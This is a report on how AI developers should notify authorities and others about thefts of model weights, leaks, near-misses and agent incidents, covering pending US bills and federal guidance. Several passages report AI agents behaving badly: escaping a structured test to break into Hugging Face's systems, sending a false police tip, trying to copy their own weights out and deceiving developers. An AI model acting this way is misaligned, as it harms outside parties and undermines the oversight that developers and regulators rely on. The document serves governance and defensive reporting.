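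A developer could leave the intruder's method out of the first notice. This would avoid spreading the method before the developer had fixed the flaw, but it would also prevent the agency from warning other developers that might have the same flaw. If the flaw is in software that many developers use, delay could be more dangerous than including the method in the notice. The agency should be able to ask for the method through a more secure channel as soon as it has reason to think that others are exposed.

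### Reports in the hands of plaintiffs

Companies and individuals often give fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery in lawsuits. A developer whose stolen model had helped somebody commit a crime could expect the victims' lawyers to ask for its report.

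Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil or criminal case against the developer that submitted it. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. The developer would still be liable for the incident if others could prove their case with information they obtained independently.

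These protections would make honest reporting safer, but they are unusually generous. Suppose Commerce learns from a report that a developer keeps its weights on a badly protected server. The bill would let Commerce use that information to prevent a risk to public safety but not to regulate the developer. If the sensible way to prevent the risk is to order the developer to move the weights, it is unclear whether the bill would allow the order.

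The protections may also fail to solve the problem of missing records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep less documentation. The bill protects reports and material that a developer creates for the "sole purpose" of reporting. An engineer's analysis of how the intruder got in is also meant to prevent another intrusion, so a court could still order the developer to hand it over. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the engineer to write less down, and everyone would know less about the theft.

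This protection would harm outsiders, because victims of a crime committed with a stolen model may have no independent way of learning about the theft. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the protection from punishment that learning calls for conflicts with accountability. A narrower protection would cover the report but let regulators use what they learned from it to demand better security.

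### The incentive not to look

If companies must report every theft they discover, a company that monitors its systems carefully will find and report more thefts than one that doesn't, and may look less safe. Arnold and Llerena similarly complain that, under voluntary disclosure, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

Developers probably have little incentive to avoid looking for stolen weights, because a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model wants to know whether a rival has it. It has much less reason to search for minor things its agents did to strangers. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the tip had not harmed Anthropic in the meantime.

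Lawmakers could require a minimum level of monitoring, such as keeping records for a year of every route out of the servers that hold the weights. They could also require developers to report regularly what they monitored, even if they found no incidents. An agency could then tell a developer that had looked and found nothing from one that had not looked.

This is still the hardest objection to answer, because somebody has to check that the monitoring works. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let Commerce demand records and issue subpoenas. Those powers would help it catch a developer that hid a theft, but they can't recover logs that the developer never kept. A harm requirement doesn't remove the problem either, because it gives the developer a reason not to find out whether its stolen model hurt anyone.

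### Near-misses and voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. A report is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets defined criteria. Sharing is a continuing exchange that depends on trust and usually runs in several directions. The Forum thinks near-misses and other precursor events generally belong in voluntary sharing. It fears that broad reporting duties would make companies more guarded, especially if telling other companies about a problem automatically triggered a duty to report it to a regulator.

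The Forum already runs such an exchange. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use it only for safety and security. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said that details of how the agreement worked in practice were unclear. In May 2026, the Forum described the permitted uses and said that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It gave no figures or examples, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

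The exchange is limited as a substitute for reports to a government because the Forum has piloted it among six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and is only exploring how to share information with government partners. News of a near-miss at OpenAI might reach Google DeepMind without reaching any authority. A hosting company such as Fireworks AI would not hear of the near-miss unless a member told it.

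The Forum's position could be reconciled with a rule that requires reporting before any harm occurs. The Forum asks for reportable incidents to have "concrete thresholds or harm categories", and the completed theft of a frontier model's weights could be a concrete threshold. It mainly opposes compulsory reports of anomalies and near-misses.

Wei and Heim give near-misses more weight and suggest that governments and industry bodies consider ways for employees, users and outsiders to report them, either through a separate system or alongside harmful events. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary in other industries but could be compulsory. Wei and Heim say researchers agree that reporting a near-miss should at least not lead to punishment, because nobody was harmed.

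Wei and Heim's comparison also gives the Forum some support, since compulsory reporting across the nine industries generally applies to severe harm, such as a patient's death or an aircraft collision. But they did not set out to cover attacks on AI systems, and they caution that security incidents may need different processes. Ortega looked at a different set of fields (nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms) and found that their rules treat near-misses or precursors of harm as incidents. Neither comparison settles how the law should treat stolen weights.

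American aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1975, has received more than two million reports. NASA does not regulate airlines. It removes identifying details from the reports, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

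The railways copied it with much less success. NASA also runs their system, but only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted operator and confidential reports were evidently not enough to get most companies to take part.

AI may have more in common with the railways than with aviation. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details and have almost no trade unions, whereas unions help run some of the other aviation schemes. A voluntary system for AI might work better if engineers could report to it without their employer joining. NIST could perhaps play NASA's role, since it does not regulate developers and earlier bills in Congress proposed voluntary AI incident reporting at NIST.

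*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that authorities in other fields collect reports of near-misses and that some let people report anonymously or in confidence. California's frontier AI law, passed the same year, has no near-miss category. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) now rates countries' reporting systems partly on whether they cover near-misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as unsolved both how far compulsory reporting should extend and how to support voluntary reporting beyond that.

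The evidence supports treating thefts and near-misses differently. Completed thefts are rare and serious, so developers should have to report each one. Most near-misses are too common and too uncertain to justify the same requirement. Developers should still have to report serious attempts to steal weights, because an intruder whom one developer stops may try another. Other developers need to know within days, and a voluntary exchange will reach them only if they are members and the first developer chooses to report the attempt to it.

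### The bills before Congress

Four proposals in Congress differ on whether reporting should wait for harm. The table applies each to a theft of weights that causes no harm and to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Proposal | Who receives the report | Developer's deadline | Theft without harm | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | Report | Probably report |
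| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | 72 hours | Report | Probably report |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | 15 days | Unclear | Probably no report |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). He says in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* that it would give the government "the information needed to act quickly".

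The seven days start when the developer knows or reasonably believes that a reportable event has occurred. If the event creates an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, Commerce must require a faster report. The developer must also send updates as it learns more. A violation could cost up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Hiding a theft for a month could therefore in principle cost $60 million.

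Of the four proposals, this one is the furthest from requiring harm before an incident must be reported. It covers serious attempts to steal weights, and it requires developers to report some model abilities before anyone has used them. For example, a developer would have to report that its model could materially help people build biological weapons, if that might seriously threaten national security or public safety.

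The near-miss clause is narrower than it first appears. It covers an event that was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only if something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. Suppose an agent is about to send its own weights to an outside server. If the transfer fails because that server happens to be offline, the near-miss clause applies. If the developer's monitoring stops the transfer, it does not. (In this example the developer would have to report either way, because the bill separately covers a model's own attempts to copy its weights out.)

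This limit reduces the number of reports, and an agency has less reason to worry about an event that a safeguard stopped. But it also gives developers an easy way to avoid reporting, since a company can nearly always claim that one of its safeguards would have stopped the event if luck had not. In aviation, events stopped by luck and events stopped by safeguards would both be worth reporting.

The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack if Commerce had designated the models, because the agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The bill's exclusion for evaluations would probably have helped OpenAI no more than California's does. It also applies only if the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment, and OpenAI would have struggled to show that.

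#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours, even if nobody had copied or used them. The same deadline would apply to loss of control and to a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls outside a test designed to elicit it.

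In the earlier example, a developer confirms on 10 March 2027 that someone has stolen its weights. Its report would be due by 13 March under the FRONTIER Act, if the period starts at confirmation, and by 17 March under Moran's bill.

The FRONTIER Act is less demanding about what developers must report. It requires the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves the remaining contents to later regulation. It also gives the agency no subpoena power, so an official could learn of a theft within three days and then have to rely on the developer to volunteer the details.

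Section 9(b) of the bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive. A federal duty to report thefts might be the most that developers faced under the original wording, but under the revision a state could also require reports of failed attempts.

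*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might be ready for a floor vote in December.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran is also a sponsor of H.R. 9917, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The main purpose of H.R. 9917 is to ensure that companies can shut down their most powerful systems and that the government can order them to. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says that companies would have 15 days to report covered incidents and that the bill was in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November.

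The bill would cover a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing and its operator had earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering it to others. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, so the bill would not cover its theft. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a new model might also be exempt for its first year on sale, when its abilities are hardest to find elsewhere. The bill might not cover the theft of an older model either, if stealing weights does not count as an incident.

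To be covered by the bill, an incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover that attack, which began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model. A company could argue that an escape from a test is no longer part of the test, but it would be better if the bill said so.

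#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has privately given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. The draft borrows language from California's AI laws. If it also borrows California's definition of an incident, developers would still not have to report a theft that hurts nobody.

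The draft would also have registered outside evaluators regularly review each covered developer and its models, and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. An evaluator who discovered that criminals had stolen a model capable of serious cyberattacks might have to report the theft before anyone was hurt. Developers would also have less incentive to avoid looking for incidents, because someone else would be looking too. The reviews would work poorly if the evaluator visited only twice a year and a theft happened between visits.

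#### What happens in January

None of these proposals is law. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Lieu wants his passed before then. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what their AI legislation will look like. The New York and Illinois reporting duties, with their harm requirement, take effect on 1 January 2027.

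## Exposure scenarios a notification policy needs to cover

The American state laws mostly require reports only after harm occurs, so developers have to decide for themselves whom to tell about most of the events described so far. They will decide better with a written policy, because engineers who find strange traffic overnight have little time to compare statutes.

### Five questions

Staff who discover a possible exposure can work through these questions in order:

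1. Which asset is involved? Staff should list everything that the intruder, agent or mistake could have reached, not just the asset that set off the alert. A server that holds weights may also hold customers' prompts, which would bring in the GDPR.
2. What happened to it? Someone may have copied it, altered it, used it without permission or published it by accident. Together, the asset and the event determine which laws could apply.
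3. How sure are we? An event is suspected while an innocent explanation remains plausible, probable once investigators think it more likely than not, and confirmed when direct evidence leaves no reasonable doubt.
4. Can we undo it? A customer can cancel a stolen key, and a hosting company can sometimes delete a stolen file before anyone moves it. The people who can reverse the damage should get the first call.
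5. Who relies on it? This includes customers, companies that built on the model, other users of the same dataset and, for a dangerous model, people who have never heard of the developer.

Staff should report a suspected event without waiting for confirmation. Several legal deadlines start from a reasonable belief or a reasonable degree of certainty, which a company may reach while its engineers still consider the event only probable.

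Gold describes companies as caught between notifying too much, which risks public alarm and lawsuits, and too little, which risks penalties if the incident surfaces later. The dilemma is less severe if a company sets a different threshold for each recipient. Suppose a private warning to a hosting company causes 1 unit of trouble and would prevent 20 units of harm if the theft is real. The warning is worth sending if the chance of a theft is above 1/20, or 5 percent. If a public announcement causes 10 units of trouble and would prevent the same harm, the chance has to be above 50 percent. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but a company can have good reason to send a private warning before it has enough evidence to justify a public announcement.

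If the damage is irreversible, a government may be better placed than the developer to help others prepare. Ortega proposes that the agency receiving a report should, where appropriate, coordinate an emergency effort to contain the harm.

### What the federal guidance recommends

The last three of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 concern affected parties, the government and the public. The agencies wrote them for control incidents, but they are also a reasonable guide for thefts and leaks. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should first meet their legal reporting duties, including any duty to report to CISA and law enforcement. They can then voluntarily report the incident or near-miss to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security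 Center (SISC). The voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since a list of compromised systems would not explain its behaviour.

The Vanguard USA reports that developers should share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". This sets no deadline, so a company's policy needs to add one. The company also needs its own severity scale, because the agencies tell developers to establish severity scores but list incident scoring as an area for future work.

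The practices are voluntary, but a National Law Review article predicts that they will become the benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

CISA's earlier guidance is a better fit when an outsider attacks an AI system. Its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook (January 2025) explains how companies can report AI incidents and vulnerabilities to CISA and its industry partners, but does not require them to. It includes checklists of useful information to send and describes how CISA can use that information to warn others.

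Companies that share information this way rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the act exempts the shared information from freedom-of-information laws and limits federal agencies to using it for cybersecurity purposes. Companies also keep legal privilege and trade-secret protection for the information they share.

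The act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An intruder's network address and the flaw the intruder exploited would both qualify. An assessment of what a stolen model can do probably would not, although an agency may need it more. A developer should therefore put the assessment in a separate document and get legal advice before sending it.

The act may also expire. Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and a defence bill that the House has passed would extend it through 2035. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the act had already lapsed twice. Staff should check that it is in force before sending anything under it.

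One report may eventually reach several agencies. CISA uses its incident form to ask about the reporter's other reporting duties, because it intends to pass reports to regulators with which it has agreements. A company should keep filing each report separately unless it knows that such an agreement covers it.

### What developers have promised

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information about any. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 standard, the second of its safety levels. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Both commitments depend on what a model can do, and neither requires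 the company to tell anyone if someone steals a copy of the model.

OpenAI told the institute that it had incident plans with thresholds for escalation and could quickly withdraw a model worldwide, as it did after an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. That withdrawal is evidence that OpenAI can correct a faulty model, but it does not commit the company to telling outsiders about a theft. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had set up a 24-hour communication protocol with government agencies for particular kinds of risk. This is closer to a notification policy, though it is the company's own description.

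These findings are a year old. California has since begun requiring large frontier developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and signatories of the European Code have accepted its deadlines. A developer's current framework may therefore be more detailed. A useful commitment should name the event, the recipient and the deadline in hours. For example, a developer could promise to notify the owner of an outside system within 24 hours of discovering that its agents have entered it.

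### Thirteen scenarios

The table applies the law as of December 2026 to a large frontier developer that sells access to its models in the United States and the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. The developer is not publicly traded, the intruder reached no defence information, and nobody has been injured. "Code" marks a commitment under the Code of Practice. The NIS2 entries apply only if the developer provides cloud computing or another service listed in NIS2.

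| Scenario | The law or the Code requires | Also advisable | What to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed theft of weights | AI Office in 5 days (Code); national authority or CSIRT in 24 hours under NIS2 | Hosting companies and the FBI the same day; CISA in 24 hours; other developers in days; the public once the thief's route is closed | Which model, what it can do without safeguards, how the thief got in |
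| Suspected theft of weights | 24 hours under NIS2, if a known intrusion could lead to theft | Hosting companies at once; CISA in 72 hours | What staff saw, what the logs cover, that theft is possible but unproven |
| Checkpoint leaked online | As for a confirmed theft, though the Code may not cover an unreleased model | The site that hosts the copy, at once; CISA in 24 hours if the model is dangerous | How far training had gone, whether the model has safeguards, known downloads |
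| Training dataset leaked | For personal data, EU authority in 72 hours unless risk is unlikely; people at high risk without undue delay; Californians in 30 days if someone acquired listed information | Suppliers whose material leaked, in days | Kinds of data, sources, dates, what people can do |
| Poison found before release | Nothing | The dataset's maintainer and other known users, in days | Dataset version, hashes of the affected files, likely date of planting |
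| Backdoor found after release | Usually nothing; 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act if attackers exploit it in an installed product | Deployers the same day; the public in days | Affected versions, the behaviour, temporary protections |
| Customer's key stolen | Usually nothing for the key alone | The customer, in hours | Which key, when and how the thief used it, what data it could reach |
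| Conversations exposed | As for a leaked dataset; also business customers without undue delay if the developer is their processor | Other affected users, in days | Dates, kinds of data, advice to replace any passwords or keys typed into a chat |
| Distillation through false accounts | Probably nothing | Other developers and CISA, in days; the public later | Patterns in the accounts and requests, without customers' prompts |
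| Outsiders use a restricted model | Doubtful (Code) | CISA or another relevant agency in 24 hours; approved users in days | What the model can do, what the outsiders asked it, whether access has ended |
| Supplier breached | A supplier that is a processor must tell the developer without undue delay; the developer may then have 72 hours under the GDPR | Affected customers and contractors, in days | What the supplier has confirmed and what it has not yet checked |
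| Agent enters an outside system | AI Office in 5 days (Code); California in 15 days if the agent deceived its developer and the other conditions are present | The system's owner, in hours; CISA, CAISSI and SISC, in days | Times, addresses, credentials used, changes made, transcripts |
| Near-miss | Nothing | CAISSI and SISC in a periodic summary; other developers in days after a serious attempt on weights | What nearly happened, and whether a safeguard or luck prevented it |

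The advisable periods are judgements about how quickly the recipient could use the information. The owner of a key can cancel it within minutes, so a notice that arrives after a week has lost most of its value. But a dataset's maintainer needs enough detail to find the poisoned files, so it may be worth spending an extra day identifying them.

Developers also need to be able to find the people they should warn. TechRadar advises organisations to make themselves easy for AI laboratories to contact and to put notification terms in their contracts with every vendor of AI agents. The terms should require notice both to and from suppliers. When a supplier has a breach, a developer may know only what the supplier has told it, and it should attribute those facts to the supplier when it warns its own customers.

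A table cannot cover every combination of events. Gold recommends rehearsing cases that do not fit the existing statutory triggers, so that staff practise deciding whom to notify. A difficult case would be an agent that steals a customer's key while under the influence of poisoned training data, because staff would have to combine three rows of the table.

### An invented case, from alert to probable theft

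Suppose a developer stores checkpoints of an unreleased model on a rented server. The newest checkpoint has 250 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so it takes up 500 gigabytes. The developer has already decided to treat itself as a cloud provider under NIS2.

| Time | What investigators learn | Chance that someone took the whole checkpoint | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 02:10 | The server has sent 60 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address in 40 minutes | 20% | Wakes the security lead |
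| Monday, 02:50 | 120 gigabytes have now left | 20% | Blocks the route and asks the cloud company to preserve its records |
| Monday, 05:00 | Traffic records cover only two days, but someone changed the password of the account involved nine days ago | 20% | Asks staff about a planned move to a new backup supplier |
| Monday, 11:00 | The backup supplier says the address is not its own | 43% | Calls the police and asks the address's host to freeze the server |
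| Tuesday, 10:00 | Nothing new | 43% | Sends the NIS2 early warning and a voluntary report to CISA |
| Thursday, 10:00 | A second connection carried another 30 gigabytes | 43% | Sends the fuller NIS2 notification and corrects its first report |
| Second Monday, 15:00 | The cloud company's bills show 410 gigabytes of unexplained traffic in the seven days without records | 75% | Reports to the AI Office and warns other developers |
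| Second Wednesday, 16:00 | Someone read all 200 pieces of the checkpoint in order during those seven days | 90% | Updates everyone it has told and prepares a public notice |

The transfer could be the planned backup, so the investigators initially put the chance of a complete theft at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. They judge the supplier's answer to be three times as likely if a complete theft occurred as if it did not, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. They give the billing records a factor of four and the reading pattern a factor of three, raising the odds to 3 to 1 and then 9 to 1. These factors are judgements, and multiplying them is valid only if each clue adds independent information. But writing them down lets colleagues challenge a particular step.

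The NIS2 period starts at 11:00 on the first Monday, when the innocent explanation fails and the developer knows about an intrusion that could lead to the theft of a trade secret. The early warning is due by 11:00 on Tuesday. At that point the developer could truthfully write:

> At 02:10 on Monday, our monitoring detected an unexplained transfer from a server that stores model checkpoints. We blocked it at 02:50. Our records so far show that 120 gigabytes went to an address we do not recognise. An intruder may have controlled the account for nine days, but our traffic records cover only the last two. The server holds a 500-gigabyte checkpoint of an unreleased model. We do not know whether anyone copied all or part of it. We will send an update by 11:00 on Thursday.

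The report gives the size of the checkpoint so that readers can see that the recorded transfer was too small to contain all of it. It does not say that someone has stolen the model, or that the developer has "no evidence of theft", which would be misleading when a week of records is missing.

American defence contractors can already file incomplete first reports. *Report a Cyber Incident*, a page from the Pentagon's cyber crime centre (DC3), lists 14 items, including the type of compromise, the technique and the outcome. Contractors must supply as much of this as they can obtain within 72 hours. The list has no separate item for gaps in the evidence, so a developer that used it as a model should explain the missing week in the narrative.

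The 120-gigabyte figure turns out to be wrong. On Thursday the developer should write that its first report gave 120 gigabytes, that it had measured only one of two connections, and that the correct figure is 150 gigabytes. If it silently replaced the number, an official who had already passed on the first figure might not notice the change.

With the second Monday's report, the 150 gigabytes in the traffic records and the 410 in the bills add up to 560, enough for the whole checkpoint. The developer can now say that a complete theft is probable, explain why, and add that it has not seen the stolen copy. A cautious signatory of the Code would count its five days from this point, without waiting for proof or relying on the possible exception for unreleased models.

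The theft is still unconfirmed on the second Wednesday, because a security scan could also have read the 200 pieces in order. If the model is dangerous, the public notice should still go out once the developer has closed the route the intruder used, and it should describe the theft as probable.

If complete billing records had shown no extra traffic in the missing week, at most 150 gigabytes, or 30 percent of the checkpoint, could have left. The developer should then have told everyone that a complete theft was very unlikely, so that they could stop searching for a full copy.

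### Evidence to keep

In the hypothetical case, the cloud company's bills provided evidence the developer had failed to keep. A policy should identify such outside records in advance and name the person who will request them, because the company holding them may delete them on its own schedule.

According to the National Law Review, the federal practices recommend preserving weights, intermediate checkpoints, test environments and network logs as far as an investigation needs them. For incidents involving agents, developers should also keep the actions and tool calls that the system rejected, which can show that an agent tried several ways out before it found one that worked. The logs should be tamper-resistant, time-stamped and detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and recorded reasoning.

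An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. TechRadar recommends treating it as a claim and checking it against logs that the agent cannot access. It also criticises the federal practices for omitting identity records, which show the account or access token used for an action, from their list of monitoring layers. In the invented case, such a record revealed the password change. The practices do recommend that humans verify key facts and that developers cross-check them with models from a different family.

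Original records matter more for AI systems than for most software, because a model may behave differently when investigators repeat the same test. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop discussed this problem.

Staff often have to preserve evidence while removing the danger. In May 2026, CISA discovered that a contractor's personal GitHub account had exposed keys to the agency's cloud systems. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense*, reports that CISA removed the files from public view, kept a copy for its investigation and replaced the credentials. Without the copy, CISA would have found it harder to establish what outsiders could have read.

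Keeping all logs forever would create a new risk, especially when they contain private conversations. A developer could keep records of transfer times, sizes and destinations for a year, since these reveal little about customers. It could keep conversations only for the accounts involved in an incident and delete them when the investigation and any lawsuits end.

One person should be in charge of the official account of what happened. Otherwise the legal team may send a regulator the 120-gigabyte figure after the engineers have corrected it. In a presentation on responding to AI crises, Google assigned responsibility for the official account to a specific role, along with control of the main communication channels. The National Law Review also advises having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, because the federal practices do not address legal privilege. Privilege can protect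 a lawyer's advice and some investigative reports, but not the underlying facts.

### Facts that should stay confidential

Some details would help attackers more than potential victims, such as an unfixed flaw, the trigger for a backdoor or the address of a server that still hosts a stolen copy. The developer should share these details only with people who can act on them. In public notices, it should also leave out customers' prompts and name other victims only if they agree.

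Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to mark how far a recipient may share a document. TLP:RED limits it to the named recipients. TLP:AMBER allows sharing within their organisations and with clients who need to know, TLP:GREEN within the wider security community, and TLP:CLEAR with anyone. NIST, NSA and CISA marked their practices TLP:CLEAR. In the invented case, the developer could send the suspicious address to other developers as TLP:AMBER and publish the date of the intrusion as TLP:CLEAR. The labels are an agreement between sender and recipient and do not override freedom-of-information laws or court orders.

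Embarrassment is not a good reason to withhold facts. The developer will be reluctant to admit that it kept only two days of traffic records, but a regulator needs that fact to judge how much it means that a search of the records found nothing. Customers need to know which model or service was involved, when, and what they should do. Leaving these facts out of a notice to protect the investigation probably does more for the developer's reputation.

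### When the police ask for silence

A public notice can warn a thief that investigators are close, as it might have done in the Storm-2139 case. Withholding notice could be even more useful after a theft of weights, if the police know where the only stolen copy is and can reach it before anyone duplicates it.

Several laws allow delayed notification. California lets a business delay notifying residents if a law enforcement agency determines that the notice would impede a criminal investigation. The EDPB accepts that a company may delay telling individuals if law enforcement advises it and the delay is justified, but the company must still report to the data-protection authority. For listed companies, the US Attorney General can initially delay an SEC filing for up to 30 days.

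Delaying notification can also harm others. If the intruder used a flaw in common software, other companies remain exposed until they are told. The police may reasonably care most about catching the thief, but a hospital that someone could attack with the stolen model's help wants to protect its systems. Secrecy may also achieve little if the thief already knows about the investigation. In the invented case, the developer cut off the transfer at 02:50 on the first Monday, which an attentive intruder would have noticed.

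If the police ask a developer to delay notices about stolen weights, the developer should ask for the request in writing, with the official's name, the notices it covers and an end date. It should keep sending confidential reports to the authorities entitled to them, and tell the police that it will warn anyone in immediate danger. Meanwhile, it can write the public notice and ask every week whether the reason for waiting still applies. If the thief posts the weights online, the developer should ask the police to lift the request that day, because the theft would then be public but the people at risk might not have heard about it.
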